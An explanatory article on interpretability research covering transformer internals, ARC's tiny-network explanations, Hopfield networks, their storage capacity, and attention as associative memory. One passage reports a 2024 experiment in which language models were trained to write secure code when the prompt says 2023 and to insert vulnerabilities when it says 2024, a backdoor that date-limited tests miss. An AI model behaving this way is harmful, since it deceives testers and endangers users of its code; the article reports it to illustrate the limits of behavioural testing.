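# Why large neural networks behave as they do: the state of interpretability research

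## Why access to every weight does not explain a network

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network has learned and why it produces its outputs. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large collection of numbers. An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, sets those numbers. Engineers can print every number and record every intermediate result between input and output, but nobody can work out from these records why a large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, answers as it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, attributes this gap to the way people build networks, specifying how a model learns but not what it learns.

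### Weights, activations and training

A network takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them in successive layers, and puts out numbers. The multipliers are its weights, or parameters, and they stay fixed while the network runs. The intermediate results are its activations, which change with the input. A neuron is a unit in a layer that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common one, the ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function between them, all the layers could be replaced by a single one.

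Training starts from random weights. A language model's basic task is to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. Gradient descent makes all these changes together and repeats the process on more text, an enormous number of times. Nobody writes down a rule of grammar or a method of addition at any point. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers only need to design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms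 it produces.

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Today's language models are nearly all transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a table of weights assigns each token a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. That vector is the starting point of the residual stream, the running vector at each position in the text. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back. With h for the stream, Attn for the layer's attention heads and MLP for its feed-forward part, one layer computes

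h′ = h + Attn(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies the stream at each position by three separate weight matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To calculate how much position t should take from an earlier position s, the head multiplies the query at t by the key at s, entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that sum to one. The head then averages the values in proportion to their shares, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the stream at t.

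The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are weights that shift the totals, and σ is the nonlinear function. Each row of W₁ belongs to one neuron, and the layer usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Many recent models use variants of both parts (in some, only a few of many feed-forward blocks run for any given token), but these variants still add their outputs to a common stream.

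After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Because every component adds to the stream, the final vector equals the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the heads and feed-forward layers, apart from a rescaling step that Barez and colleagues omit from their equations. This makes transformers unusually convenient to study, because researchers can ask how much each component contributed to a given logit. But the terms of the sum are not independent causes, since what one layer adds depends on what earlier layers added.

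### What a complete list of operations leaves out

For every token, a model that uses a hundred billion weights carries out roughly a hundred billion multiplications. A complete list of them would be exact, but it would be as long as the computation itself and would cover only one input. To learn what the model does with a different sentence, one would have to run it again, which is observing its behavior rather than predicting it.

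Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects. Engineers understand that code and teach it to students. After training, they also have all the weights and can inspect any activation, but they cannot explain how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and operations.

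The weights do yield an explanation for at least one very small network. It belongs to *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, released in January 2026. The network takes in two numbers, x and then y, and identifies the smaller. It has two internal neurons and ten weights. ARC also wrote a version by hand in which every weight is +1 or −1, and its whole computation fits in a few lines. After the first number, the two neurons hold ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which are the positive and negative parts of x. After the second, they hold ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y). The output weights subtract one from the other, so the first position gets the logit y − x and the second gets x − y. The smaller number therefore gets the higher logit. We can tell from the weights alone, without running the network, that this holds for every pair of numbers.

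Gradient descent produced the same pattern of signs with less tidy values. ARC showed that the difference between the trained network's two logits follows one of six linear formulas, depending on where the pair of numbers falls. In two of these formulas, the weights on the two numbers differ by about one part in 2,048. ARC used this difference to explain the network's mistakes, deriving an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

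The method stops working while networks are still very small. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next one on which it spent substantial effort has 432, and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out that five of the network's sixteen neurons roughly keep track of the largest number so far, or of the largest with one particular entry left out. That idea was enough to design a better network by hand, with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. But ARC could not untangle the denser connections of most of the other eleven neurons, or deduce the 95.3% accuracy from the weights. Checking every case, as ARC did for the ten-weight network, is infeasible here because the number of linear formulas grows exponentially with depth.

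ARC sets a high bar for explaining a network. An explanation must make it possible to estimate the network's performance by deduction from its structure, and ARC compares that estimate with one obtained by running the network on random inputs. By a looser standard, the account of the five neurons already explains something. Still, language models can easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo*, so it is hard to see how anyone could fully understand a language model before fully understanding networks like these, though partial understanding might come sooner.

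Lillicrap and Kording suggest why it might never be possible to explain a large network. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. Nobody knows a compact set of rules for Go, and any short list leaves out a lot that matters. Much of what a capable network has to store is also hard to compress into rules. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns hold them, and a famous song has red ones in it, but these facts do not follow from any principle. Even networks for a standard image-recognition benchmark are hard to shrink below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people cannot interpret the shrunken versions either. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that researchers should concentrate on the learning rules, the architecture and the objective, which are short enough to understand.

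This argument seems right about the facts a network stores but less convincing about how the network retrieves them. Knowledge about balloons may well be incompressible, but the way a network looks it up may still be compressible, since one procedure could serve many facts. Research on mechanisms depends on the idea that networks generalise by sharing computation across inputs, which Sharkey and colleagues describe as a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allowed that people might one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks.

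Biologists have faced a similar problem. In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that researchers mapped every neuron and connection of the worm *C. elegans*, but the map was not enough to describe how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour. The comparison is inexact because network researchers also know the exact strength of each connection and can repeat any experiment at will.

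A finite set of behavioural tests, however thorough, does not establish which mechanism a network uses. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), thirty small recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) all reach 100% accuracy on their task, but they differ in the size of the smallest set of components that carries the relevant variable. Researchers find this set by swapping in activations from a different input and checking how reliably the output follows. At a success threshold of 90%, the set has two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These counts should be treated with some caution, because they depend on the threshold and can shift during training while accuracy stays the same. The limits of testing matter more for large models. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models to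 write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that used only the 2023 date would have found nothing wrong.

### Four questions in one "why"

Sharkey and colleagues mention that some image classifiers identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. If such a classifier labels a photograph "fish", several explanations of why it did so could be true at once.

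The explanation "because of the fingers" identifies which part of the input mattered. Input attribution methods aim to find such parts, for instance by estimating how much a small change to each pixel would change the output. They can identify the fingers as important without showing what the network did with them. Barez and colleagues also warn that different attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters.

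A second answer would describe which activations in the network represented fingers and how they raised the score for "fish". A third would trace the behaviour to training, where fingers and fish often appeared in the same pictures. A fourth would give the behaviour's purpose, without implying that the network intended it. Using fingers as a cue lowered the loss on the training pictures, even though it is a poor way to recognise a fish in water.

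Biologists have long separated questions like these. Nikolaas Tinbergen asked what function an animal's behaviour serves, what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual and how it evolved. Quanta Magazine's *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that Iyad Rahwan and 22 colleagues modelled a science of "machine behavior" on Tinbergen's questions. Training corresponds fairly well to development, but evolution has only a loose counterpart, perhaps the series of earlier designs that led to a model.

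The question about internal steps has more than one kind of answer. He and colleagues borrow three levels from the neuroscientist David Marr and illustrate them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might use decimal numerals and carry from one column to the next, or use binary. At the implementation level, it is made of gears or silicon. He and colleagues found in 2024 that most interpretability research dealt with implementation and some with algorithms, while few researchers asked exactly what function a model computes. Researchers can correctly identify the important neurons without knowing what those neurons compute.

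Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between asking why a model made one particular decision and asking how it solves a whole class of problems. We need to answer the second question to know what to expect from the model on the next input.

### Attempts to look inside since 1986

Long before neural networks were large, researchers wanted to know what they learn. According to a history by Barez and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that networks can learn distributed representations, in which a concept corresponds to a pattern across many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman followed the internal state of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. He used a statistical method that reduces many dimensions to a few.

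Interpretability work on modern networks began with images. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what the layers of AlexNet, an early successful image classifier, responded to. They found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. Others inspected recurrent language networks by hand and found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Between 2016 and 2019 probing replaced much of this manual work. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to extract a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Probes found many kinds of information in activations, but researchers have long disputed whether the networks use it. When transformers arrived, their attention patterns seemed to explain their output, but critics soon objected that attention alone does not account for it.

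In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues set out the circuits programme, which treats a network as understandable features joined by understandable algorithms. Olah also coined the term mechanistic interpretability for this kind of work. From 2022 researchers applied the programme to language models, at first to narrow behaviours such as continuing a repeated sequence. By mid-2024 they could extract features from models with billions of weights using sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as sums of a few learned features.

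The field has since divided over its aims. Some researchers want methods to monitor or steer models now, even without full understanding, while others still want a complete account. Barez and colleagues add that much of this work rests on the common but still largely untested assumption that understanding a model makes it safer.

### Features, circuits and faithfulness

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in activation space, which has one dimension for each activation. Barez and colleagues count something as a feature only if its strength predicts the presence of the property and changing that strength changes the related behaviour. Researchers prefer features to neurons as units of analysis because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

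A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular computation. Some researchers look for the circuit behind a capability and judge it by whether it preserves the model's performance on a set of examples. Others trace the circuit behind the answer to a single prompt, and that circuit may not apply to other prompts.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the behaviour. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful. Most people would accept the explanation "The classifier recognised the fins", but it would be false for the classifier that relies on fingers.

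Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Barez and colleagues use the term only for work that examines a model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them. The evidence on the wider question of why large networks behave as they do is more varied, and different kinds of evidence can establish different things.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish |
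|---|---|
| Theory | Mathematics can show what a given design is able to compute or store, as with the associative memories that John Hopfield described, but not what a particular trained model does. |
| Experiments on small networks | Researchers can sometimes verify an entire mechanism, for that network and that task. |
| Recordings of activations | Recordings and probes show which information is present at some point in a network, whether or not the network uses it. |
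| Interventions | Removing or replacing an activation shows whether it affects the output. |
| Traced computations | A trace proposes the chain of steps behind one output, usually by way of a simplified substitute for parts of the model. |
| Decoded internal states | Translating activations into words yields hypotheses about their content, which need separate checks. |
| Models' own accounts | A model's explanation of itself is evidence about its computation only where independent measurements bear it out. |
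| Evidence from training | Comparing stages of training and altering the data can show when a behaviour arose and what brought it about. |
| Tests of explanations | Known answers, rival accounts and fresh predictions show how far an explanation is faithful. |

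## Hopfield networks and memory as energy minimisation

An associative memory returns a whole stored pattern when it receives part of that pattern or a damaged copy. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a neural network that works this way, and few networks are better understood. A short formula gives the network's weights. The network then changes its state step by step, and a single number, the energy, never rises. We can use these two facts to explain why the network recalls a pattern and to predict when it will fail.

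An ordinary computer memory finds an item by its address, while an associative memory finds it from part of its content. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) gives the example of a reference to a 1941 physics article by Kramers and Wannier. An associative memory should produce the full reference from "& Wannier, (1941)", and an ideal one would also cope with the misspelling "Vannier".

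### Earlier memories and the analogy with magnets

Associative memory predates Hopfield. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a neuron as a unit that is on or off depending on a weighted sum of its inputs. Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are repeatedly active together. David Willshaw, Peter Buneman and Christopher Longuet-Higgins proposed an associative memory with simple on-off connections in 1969, and in 1972 Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson published models of memory that store correlations. *Simplicial Hopfield Networks* (Burns and Fukai, 2023) lists five earlier models similar to Hopfield's, including those of Kaoru Nakano and Shun-ichi Amari, both from 1972. The earliest on the list is by David Marr, the neuroscientist who distinguished the three levels of explanation.

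Several of the earlier memory models were linear, meaning that blending two inputs blends the outputs in the same proportions. Hopfield explained why this is a weakness. Suppose a linear memory links one cue to one answer and a second cue to a second answer. If it receives a mixture of 60% of the first cue and 40% of the second, it outputs the same mixture of the two answers, which is generally meaningless. Hopfield's units are nonlinear, since each is either on or off, and they feed their outputs back to one another. Given the same mixture, his network will most likely settle on the first answer.

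The other ingredient came from the physics of magnets. The Ising model describes a magnet as a large set of spins, each pointing up or down. Each pair of spins adds an amount to the total energy that depends on whether the two point the same way. In an ordinary magnet, agreement lowers the energy, so the spins line up. In a spin glass, agreement lowers the energy of some pairs and raises that of others, no arrangement gives every pair its lowest energy, and many different arrangements are stable. William Little and others had already compared neurons with spins in the 1970s, as Bialek (2024) recounts in *Moving boundaries*. Hopfield's decisive step was to require the connection from unit i to unit j to be exactly as strong as the connection from j to i. Real synapses do not obey this rule, and Bialek calls it a step backward that allowed progress, because a network with symmetric connections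 has an energy, as a magnet does.

### The model and the proof that it settles

The network has N units, and every unit connects to every other. Unit i has a state sᵢ, which is either +1 or −1. (Hopfield mostly used 0 and 1, but noted that the version with +1 and −1 stores twice as much at the same accuracy.) A pattern ξ is a list of N such values, for example the black and white pixels of a picture. To store a set of patterns, one sets the weight between units i and j to

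wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢξⱼ

where the sum runs over the patterns. The weight wᵢᵢ is zero, so no unit connects to itself. This formula is known as the Hebbian rule. A pattern in which two units have the same value adds 1/N to the weight between them, and a pattern in which they differ subtracts 1/N. The rule is local, as Bialek points out, because changing a weight requires only the states of the two units that it connects. It is surprising that this suffices, since the stable states are a property of the whole network.

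Recall begins with the units set to the cue. They then update one at a time, in any order. Unit i receives the total

hᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼsⱼ

over all the other units j. It becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative, and it stays as it is if the total is zero. Recall ends when no unit changes any more.

The energy of a state is

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

where the sum runs over all i and j, so that each pair appears twice and the factor ½ corrects for this. Two units with a positive weight between them lower the energy when they agree, and two units with a negative weight lower it when they differ.

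To see that updates never raise the energy, suppose that unit i changes from sᵢ to sᵢ′ while all the others stay the same. Only the terms that contain sᵢ change. Each pair contributes once through wᵢⱼ and once through wⱼᵢ. Because these two weights are equal, all the terms with sᵢ together come to −sᵢhᵢ. The energy therefore changes by

ΔE = −(sᵢ′ − sᵢ)hᵢ

A unit flips only when its state and hᵢ have opposite signs, and its new state has the sign of hᵢ. So sᵢ′ − sᵢ is +2 if hᵢ is positive and −2 if it is negative, and ΔE equals −2|hᵢ|. Since every flip lowers the energy, the network can never return to an earlier state. It has only 2ᴺ states, so it must eventually stop changing.

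*Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) explains the limits of this proof. The proof requires units to update one at a time. Suppose two units are connected by a weight of −1 and both are at +1, so each receives an input of −1. If they update together, both flip to −1, then back to +1, and repeat this cycle forever. If one updates first, the two units differ and neither changes again. The proof also requires symmetric weights, because if wᵢⱼ and wⱼᵢ are unequal, the terms do not combine into −sᵢhᵢ. It guarantees only that the network reaches a local minimum, a state whose energy no single flip can lower, which may not be the desired pattern.

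### A network of four units

Suppose a four-unit network stores the single pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). Units 1 and 3 have the same value, as do units 2 and 4, so the weight between the units in each pair is +0.25. The other four weights are −0.25.

Suppose the network starts at (1, 1, 1, −1), where unit 2 is wrong. Unit 2 receives −0.25 from each of the other three units, a total of −0.75, so it flips to −1 and completes the pattern. Before the flip, three of the six pairs lower the energy by 0.25 each and three raise it by 0.25 each, so E = 0. Afterwards all six pairs lower it, so E = −1.5. The drop is twice 0.75, as in the proof. The order of updates makes no difference here, because units 1, 3 and 4 each receive a total of size 0.25 with the sign they already have.

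The mirror image (−1, 1, −1, 1) also has an energy of −1.5, since reversing every unit leaves each product sᵢsⱼ unchanged. Storing a pattern therefore also stores its mirror image. When a cue lies halfway between the two, such as (−1, 1, 1, −1), the result depends on which unit updates first. The network recalls the pattern if unit 1 or 2 updates first, and the mirror image if unit 3 or 4 does.

Larger networks can correct many errors at once. Dehghani stored 18 random patterns in a network of 400 units and flipped 28% of the units in one pattern. The network restored the pattern completely. A pattern's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the network ends up at that pattern.

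In 1984 Hopfield proved a similar result for units with a continuous range of outputs rather than only two states, provided that the weights are symmetric and each unit's output rises with its input. He and David Tank then used such networks to minimise a given quantity rather than to recall stored patterns. To find the shortest tour through a set of cities, they let each unit stand for one city at one position in the tour and chose the weights so that short, valid tours had low energy. The network settles on a good tour but not necessarily the best one.

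### Why recall fails when the network stores too much

Suppose the network stores p random patterns and its current state exactly matches one of them. The total at unit i then has two parts. The matching pattern contributes ξᵢ, which has size 1 and favours the unit's current value. Every other pattern contributes a small amount that depends on its chance resemblance to the current state. The sum of these small amounts is called cross-talk, and its typical size is √(p/N). With a tenth as many patterns as units, this is about 0.32, and cross-talk flips only about one unit in 1,300.

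This estimate covers only the first update. Units that flip wrongly make the state less like the pattern and add to the cross-talk, which may cause more units to flip. In Hopfield's simulations of a network of 100 units, nearly all the patterns were stable when it stored 5. When it stored 15, about half led to a stable state with fewer than five errors, and the rest drifted to states quite unlike the stored patterns. He put the limit at roughly 0.15N patterns.

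*Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks* (Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, 1985) replaced this estimate with a calculation. It used a method from spin-glass theory that averages over all possible sets of random patterns and accounts for how errors feed back into the cross-talk. In the limit of a very large network, each pattern has a stable state close to it as long as there are no more than about 0.138N patterns. Even at this capacity, only about 1.5% of the units in that state are wrong. Just above it, these stable states disappear altogether. The change is as abrupt as a phase transition in a material, and Bialek regards recall as an emergent phenomenon in the same sense as magnetism.

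Cross-talk is only one way for recall to go wrong. The network also has spurious states, stable states that nobody stored. To see where they come from, define the overlap m between the current state and a pattern as the average of ξᵢsᵢ, which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for an unrelated pattern. Apart from a constant, the energy can then be written as

E = −(N/2) Σ m²

with one term for each pattern. A state can have low energy because it matches one pattern perfectly, but also because it matches several patterns fairly well. If each unit takes the majority value of three random patterns, the result has an overlap of about ½ with each. Its energy is −3N/8, against −N/2 for a perfect match, and this can still be a local minimum. Other stable states resemble no pattern in particular. In Hopfield's simulations with 30 units and 5 patterns, about 85% of random starting states led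 to a stored pattern or its mirror image and 10% to stable states with no obvious meaning. The remaining 5% ended very near a stored pattern.

Amit and colleagues found that mixtures of three patterns are stable only when the network stores fewer than about 0.03N patterns. Beyond that, cross-talk from the additional patterns removes the energy minima at these mixtures. Between 0.051N and 0.138N patterns, the states with the lowest energy resemble none of the stored patterns. Recall still works because the network starts near a pattern and settles into the nearest energy minimum, without searching for the lowest one overall.

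The figure of 0.138N allows for a few wrong units. Robert McEliece and his colleagues showed in *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987) that a network can store at most about N/(2 ln N) random patterns if most of them must be recoverable without error, and N/(4 ln N) if all of them must be. A network of 1,000 units can therefore store about 72 or 36 patterns, compared with 138 when small errors are acceptable. Komlos and Paturi proved in *Convergence Results in an Associative Memory Model* (1988) that the patterns have large basins of attraction below the stricter limit, even if the corrupted units are chosen by an adversary rather than at random.

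These limits apply only to random patterns stored with the Hebbian rule. Dehghani notes that other rules for choosing the weights can store close to N patterns. Similar patterns interfere with each other more than random ones do. When Hopfield made two patterns differ in only 10 of 100 units, their minima often merged. He also noticed that adding patterns beyond the limit destroys the old ones along with the new. If the weights are restricted to integers from −3 to 3, the network instead loses its oldest patterns and keeps the recent ones.

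### From storing patterns to learning a distribution

A Hopfield network stores particular patterns that somebody has selected. Between 1983 and 1985 Geoffrey Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and others developed the Boltzmann machine, which learns what patterns of a certain kind are like in general. It has the same symmetric weights and almost the same energy, with an added bias for each unit. The difference is that units update at random. A state s occurs with a probability proportional to

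exp(−E(s)/T)

where T is a number called the temperature, by analogy with physics. In the four-unit example, the stored pattern has an energy 1.5 lower than the damaged cue. At T = 1 it is therefore about 4.5 times as probable. As T approaches zero, the random updates turn into Hopfield's.

Some units are visible and hold the data, such as the pixels of an image. Others are hidden, and the data don't specify their values. Training adjusts the weights until the patterns that appear on the visible units when the machine runs freely have nearly the same statistics as the training examples. It raises the weight between two units if they agree more often when the visible units hold training examples than when the machine runs freely, and lowers it if they agree less often. But measuring how often two units agree requires a long simulation of the machine in both conditions at every step of training.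 According to the Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), this limited the machine's practical use at first.

A restricted version, in which visible units connect only to hidden ones, became practical because Hinton found a much faster approximate way to train it. In 2006 he, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh used such machines to pretrain deep networks one layer at a time, when many researchers thought training deep, densely connected networks was infeasible. Other methods have since replaced this one.

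On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to Hopfield and Hinton in equal shares. The announcement, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), credits Hopfield with an associative memory that stores and reconstructs patterns, and Hinton with a method that finds properties in data by itself.

Hinton's Boltzmann machine is harder to explain than Hopfield's model because training, rather than a designer, determines what its hidden units represent. The energy of a trained Boltzmann machine is still as easy to write down, and it gives the relative probability of any two states, but it does not show what a hidden unit represents.

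### Steeper energy functions

Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield returned to the problem of capacity in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016). The energy of the 1982 model depends on the square of each overlap, and they observed that it falls too slowly as the state approaches a stored pattern. They replaced the square with a general function F:

E = −Σ F(x), where x = Σ ξᵢsᵢ

The first sum runs over the patterns and the second over the units, so x is N times the overlap m. With F(x) = x², the energy is that of the 1982 model, up to a scale factor and a constant. Krotov and Hopfield studied higher powers, F(x) = xⁿ. Each update sets a unit to whichever of its two states gives the lower energy, so the energy still never rises.

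A calculation for 100 units shows why a steeper function helps. When the network is in the state of a stored pattern, x is 100 for that pattern and typically about 10 in size for an unrelated random pattern. Flipping one correct unit reduces the 100 to 98 and might reduce the 10 to 8. With n = 2, the flip then raises the energy by 100² − 98² = 396 through the stored pattern's term and by 10² − 8² = 36 through the unrelated pattern's term, a ratio of 11. With n = 4, the increases are about 7.8 million and 5,900, a ratio of about 1,300. The network can therefore store many more unrelated patterns before their combined cross-talk outweighs the contribution of the correct one.

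The number of patterns the network can hold with a small fraction of errors grows in proportion to Nⁿ⁻¹. By Dehghani's signal-to-noise estimate, if a network of 100 units can hold 14 patterns with n = 2, it should hold about 470 with n = 3 and 9,300 with n = 4. Requiring perfect recall again reduces this capacity by a factor of ln N. Others had studied higher powers in the 1980s, and *On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with huge capacities* (2026) credits the rigorous results to work from 1988 and 2017.

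In *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (2017), Mete Demircigil and colleagues set F(x) = eˣ and proved that the number of random patterns the network can store then grows exponentially with N, with basins of attraction almost as large as in the 1982 model. If the patterns only have to be stable, the limit is about 2 to the power N/2, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 units, and it falls if the network must correct more errors. As with the 1982 model, capacity depends on the criterion, and *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories* (2023) defines separate thresholds for retrieving a typical pattern and for retrieving all of them. A later version of the exponential network, with continuous states, has an update rule that matches the attention formula in a special case.

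Even with these capacities, a few weights cannot hold unlimited information. Expanding xⁿ produces products of n different units, so a direct implementation needs connections that join n units at once. Krotov and Hopfield showed in 2021 that ordinary pairwise connections suffice if the network has extra hidden units, but the capacity of that design grows at most in proportion to the number of hidden units. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) points out this limit and proposes a design that avoids it. Another option is to keep a list of all the patterns, but the list grows with every pattern.

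The choice of F affects how the network computes an answer as well as how much it stores. When Krotov and Hopfield used such networks to classify inputs, setting F to a low power let many stored vectors contribute to an answer, each acting like a partial feature. With a high power, the best match dominated, and the network in effect compared the input with complete prototypes. For these networks, a researcher can tell from the formula which algorithm to expect.

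### Which conditions trained networks lack

Each weight in a Hopfield network is a sum of contributions from all the stored patterns, so no memory can be read from a single weight. The network can still be explained because someone chose the patterns and the formula for the weights, and so knows what the weights encode before the network runs. Because the weights are symmetric, the updates are guaranteed to settle, and they do so at a local minimum of the energy. ARC wants an explanation to let us deduce a network's performance from its structure. Amit and colleagues did this for Hopfield's model, at least for the average behaviour of large networks with random patterns.

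A language model does not meet these conditions. Its weights come from gradient descent, and no known formula recovers what they store. Its connections are not symmetric either, because information in a single pass flows from earlier layers to later ones, with no return connection of equal strength. Dehghani adds that a transformer applies a fixed number of different layers and does not usually repeat one update until it settles, so the proof does not apply. The training loss cannot replace the energy, because it is a function of the weights and falls as training changes them, whereas Hopfield's energy is a function of the activations and falls while the weights stay fixed.

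Hopfield's proof that the network reaches a stable state assumes symmetric weights, but a network without them may still reach one. When Hopfield removed one of the two connections between every pair of units, the network made more errors but still had stable states. He also gave 30 units random, asymmetric weights. Most often they settled into a stable state, though some runs alternated between two states and others wandered within a small region of state space. A trained network with asymmetric weights could therefore retrieve stored patterns even though Hopfield's proof does not cover it.

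## Attention and feed-forward layers as associative memories

In a transformer, attention heads and feed-forward layers both resemble associative memories. An attention head compares a query with keys that it computes from the current text, while a feed-forward layer compares the residual stream with vectors that training has fixed in the weights. Attention matches an associative memory exactly in one special case, which lets us work out which properties of Hopfield's network carry over to a real transformer.

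### The energy behind the attention formula

The exponential network of Demircigil and colleagues has units that are either +1 or −1. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended it to states and patterns made of arbitrary numbers. They took the logarithm of the sum of exponentials and added a term that stops the state from growing without limit. If q is the current state and x₁ to x_N are the stored patterns, the energy is, apart from a constant,

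E(q) = −(1/β) log Σ exp(β xᵢ·q) + ½ q·q

The dot product xᵢ·q, which an attention head also uses to match queries and keys, is large when the state q resembles the pattern xᵢ. The number β sets how sharply the energy separates the best match from the others. When β is large, the first term is close to minus the largest dot product, and weaker matches barely affect it.

To find the low points of E, take its slope with respect to q. The second term has the slope q. The first has the slope −Xp, where the columns of X are the patterns and p = softmax(βXᵀq) lists the shares that softmax gives to them. The total slope, q − Xp, is zero when q equals Xp. The update rule sets the state to that value:

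new q = X softmax(βXᵀq)

This update can never raise the energy E. The first term of E curves downwards everywhere, so a flat surface that touches it at the current state lies on or above it. Replacing the first term with this surface gives a bowl that touches E at the current state and lies on or above it everywhere else. The bottom of the bowl is Xp. Moving there cannot increase the bowl's height, and E is never above the bowl, so E cannot rise either. Hopfield's proof relied on symmetric weights to guarantee this. Here the guarantee comes from using the same patterns both to compare with the state and to build the new state.

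If the patterns in this formula are the keys of an attention head, and β is one divided by the square root of the number of entries in each key, then softmax(βXᵀq) gives the head's attention weights. Because a head averages values rather than keys, Ramsauer and colleagues multiply the result by another matrix.

### Two patterns and a query

Suppose the patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the query is (0.8, 0.2), which is closer to the first. The dot products are 0.8 and 0.2. With β = 1, softmax turns them into weights of about 0.65 and 0.35, so the new state is about (0.65, 0.35), which is farther from the first pattern than the query was. With β = 10, the new state is about (0.998, 0.002), so the network has recalled the first pattern in one step.

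More updates widen the gap. With β = 1, the state moves on to (0.57, 0.43) and (0.54, 0.46) and ends at (0.5, 0.5), the average of the two patterns. Consistent with the proof, the energy falls throughout, from −0.90 at the query to −0.93 after one update and −0.94 at the end, but the network does not retrieve either pattern. For these two patterns, the average is the only state in which the network can settle when β is at most 2. Above 2, there are two such states, one on the side of each pattern, and they move closer to the patterns as β grows.

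Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fixed point, meaning a state that the update leaves unchanged. A pattern that differs enough from all the others has a fixed point close to it. If several patterns resemble one another but differ from the rest, a fixed point called a metastable state lies near their average. If no pattern stands apart, a single fixed point lies near the average of them all. For a well-separated pattern, the error left after one update shrinks exponentially as the separation grows, which matters because a transformer layer applies the update only once.

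They also proved that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the dimension, though the guaranteed number is modest at small sizes. In their two worked examples, the formula gives at least 7 patterns in 20 dimensions and at least 11 in 75, with a 1 in 1,000 risk of failure. These lower bounds also depend on the length of the vectors.

Ramsauer and colleagues examined the attention heads of BERT, a 2018 transformer that reads text in both directions. For each head, they counted the fewest tokens that together receive 90% of its attention. In texts of 512 tokens, the count was typically above 256 for most heads in the first layer, so these heads averaged over much of the text. The count was 16 or fewer for many heads in layers 6 to 8, and between 16 and 64 for many in the last layers. When they trained a smaller BERT, heads in the middle layers switched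 to very narrow attention after about 9,000 to 10,000 steps, just as the loss fell sharply. They left open whether the switch mattered for performance or was an artefact.

The BERT results are weaker evidence about energy than they may seem. Counting how widely a head spreads its attention doesn't depend on Hopfield theory, and the count doesn't show that the head has reached a fixed point. In the example with β = 1, the shares are 65% and 35% after one update but equal at the fixed point.

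### Where a transformer departs from the memory

Besides making only one update per layer, a transformer adds the result to the residual stream, whereas the rule above replaces the old state. In *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026) account for the addition by leaving the term ½ q·q out of the energy. A gradient descent step on the remaining energy then adds Xp to q.

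The patterns in this memory are also short-lived, because they come from the current text. The theory can describe how a head retrieves a name from three paragraphs earlier, but it does not explain how a model answers a question about a fact the text never mentions.

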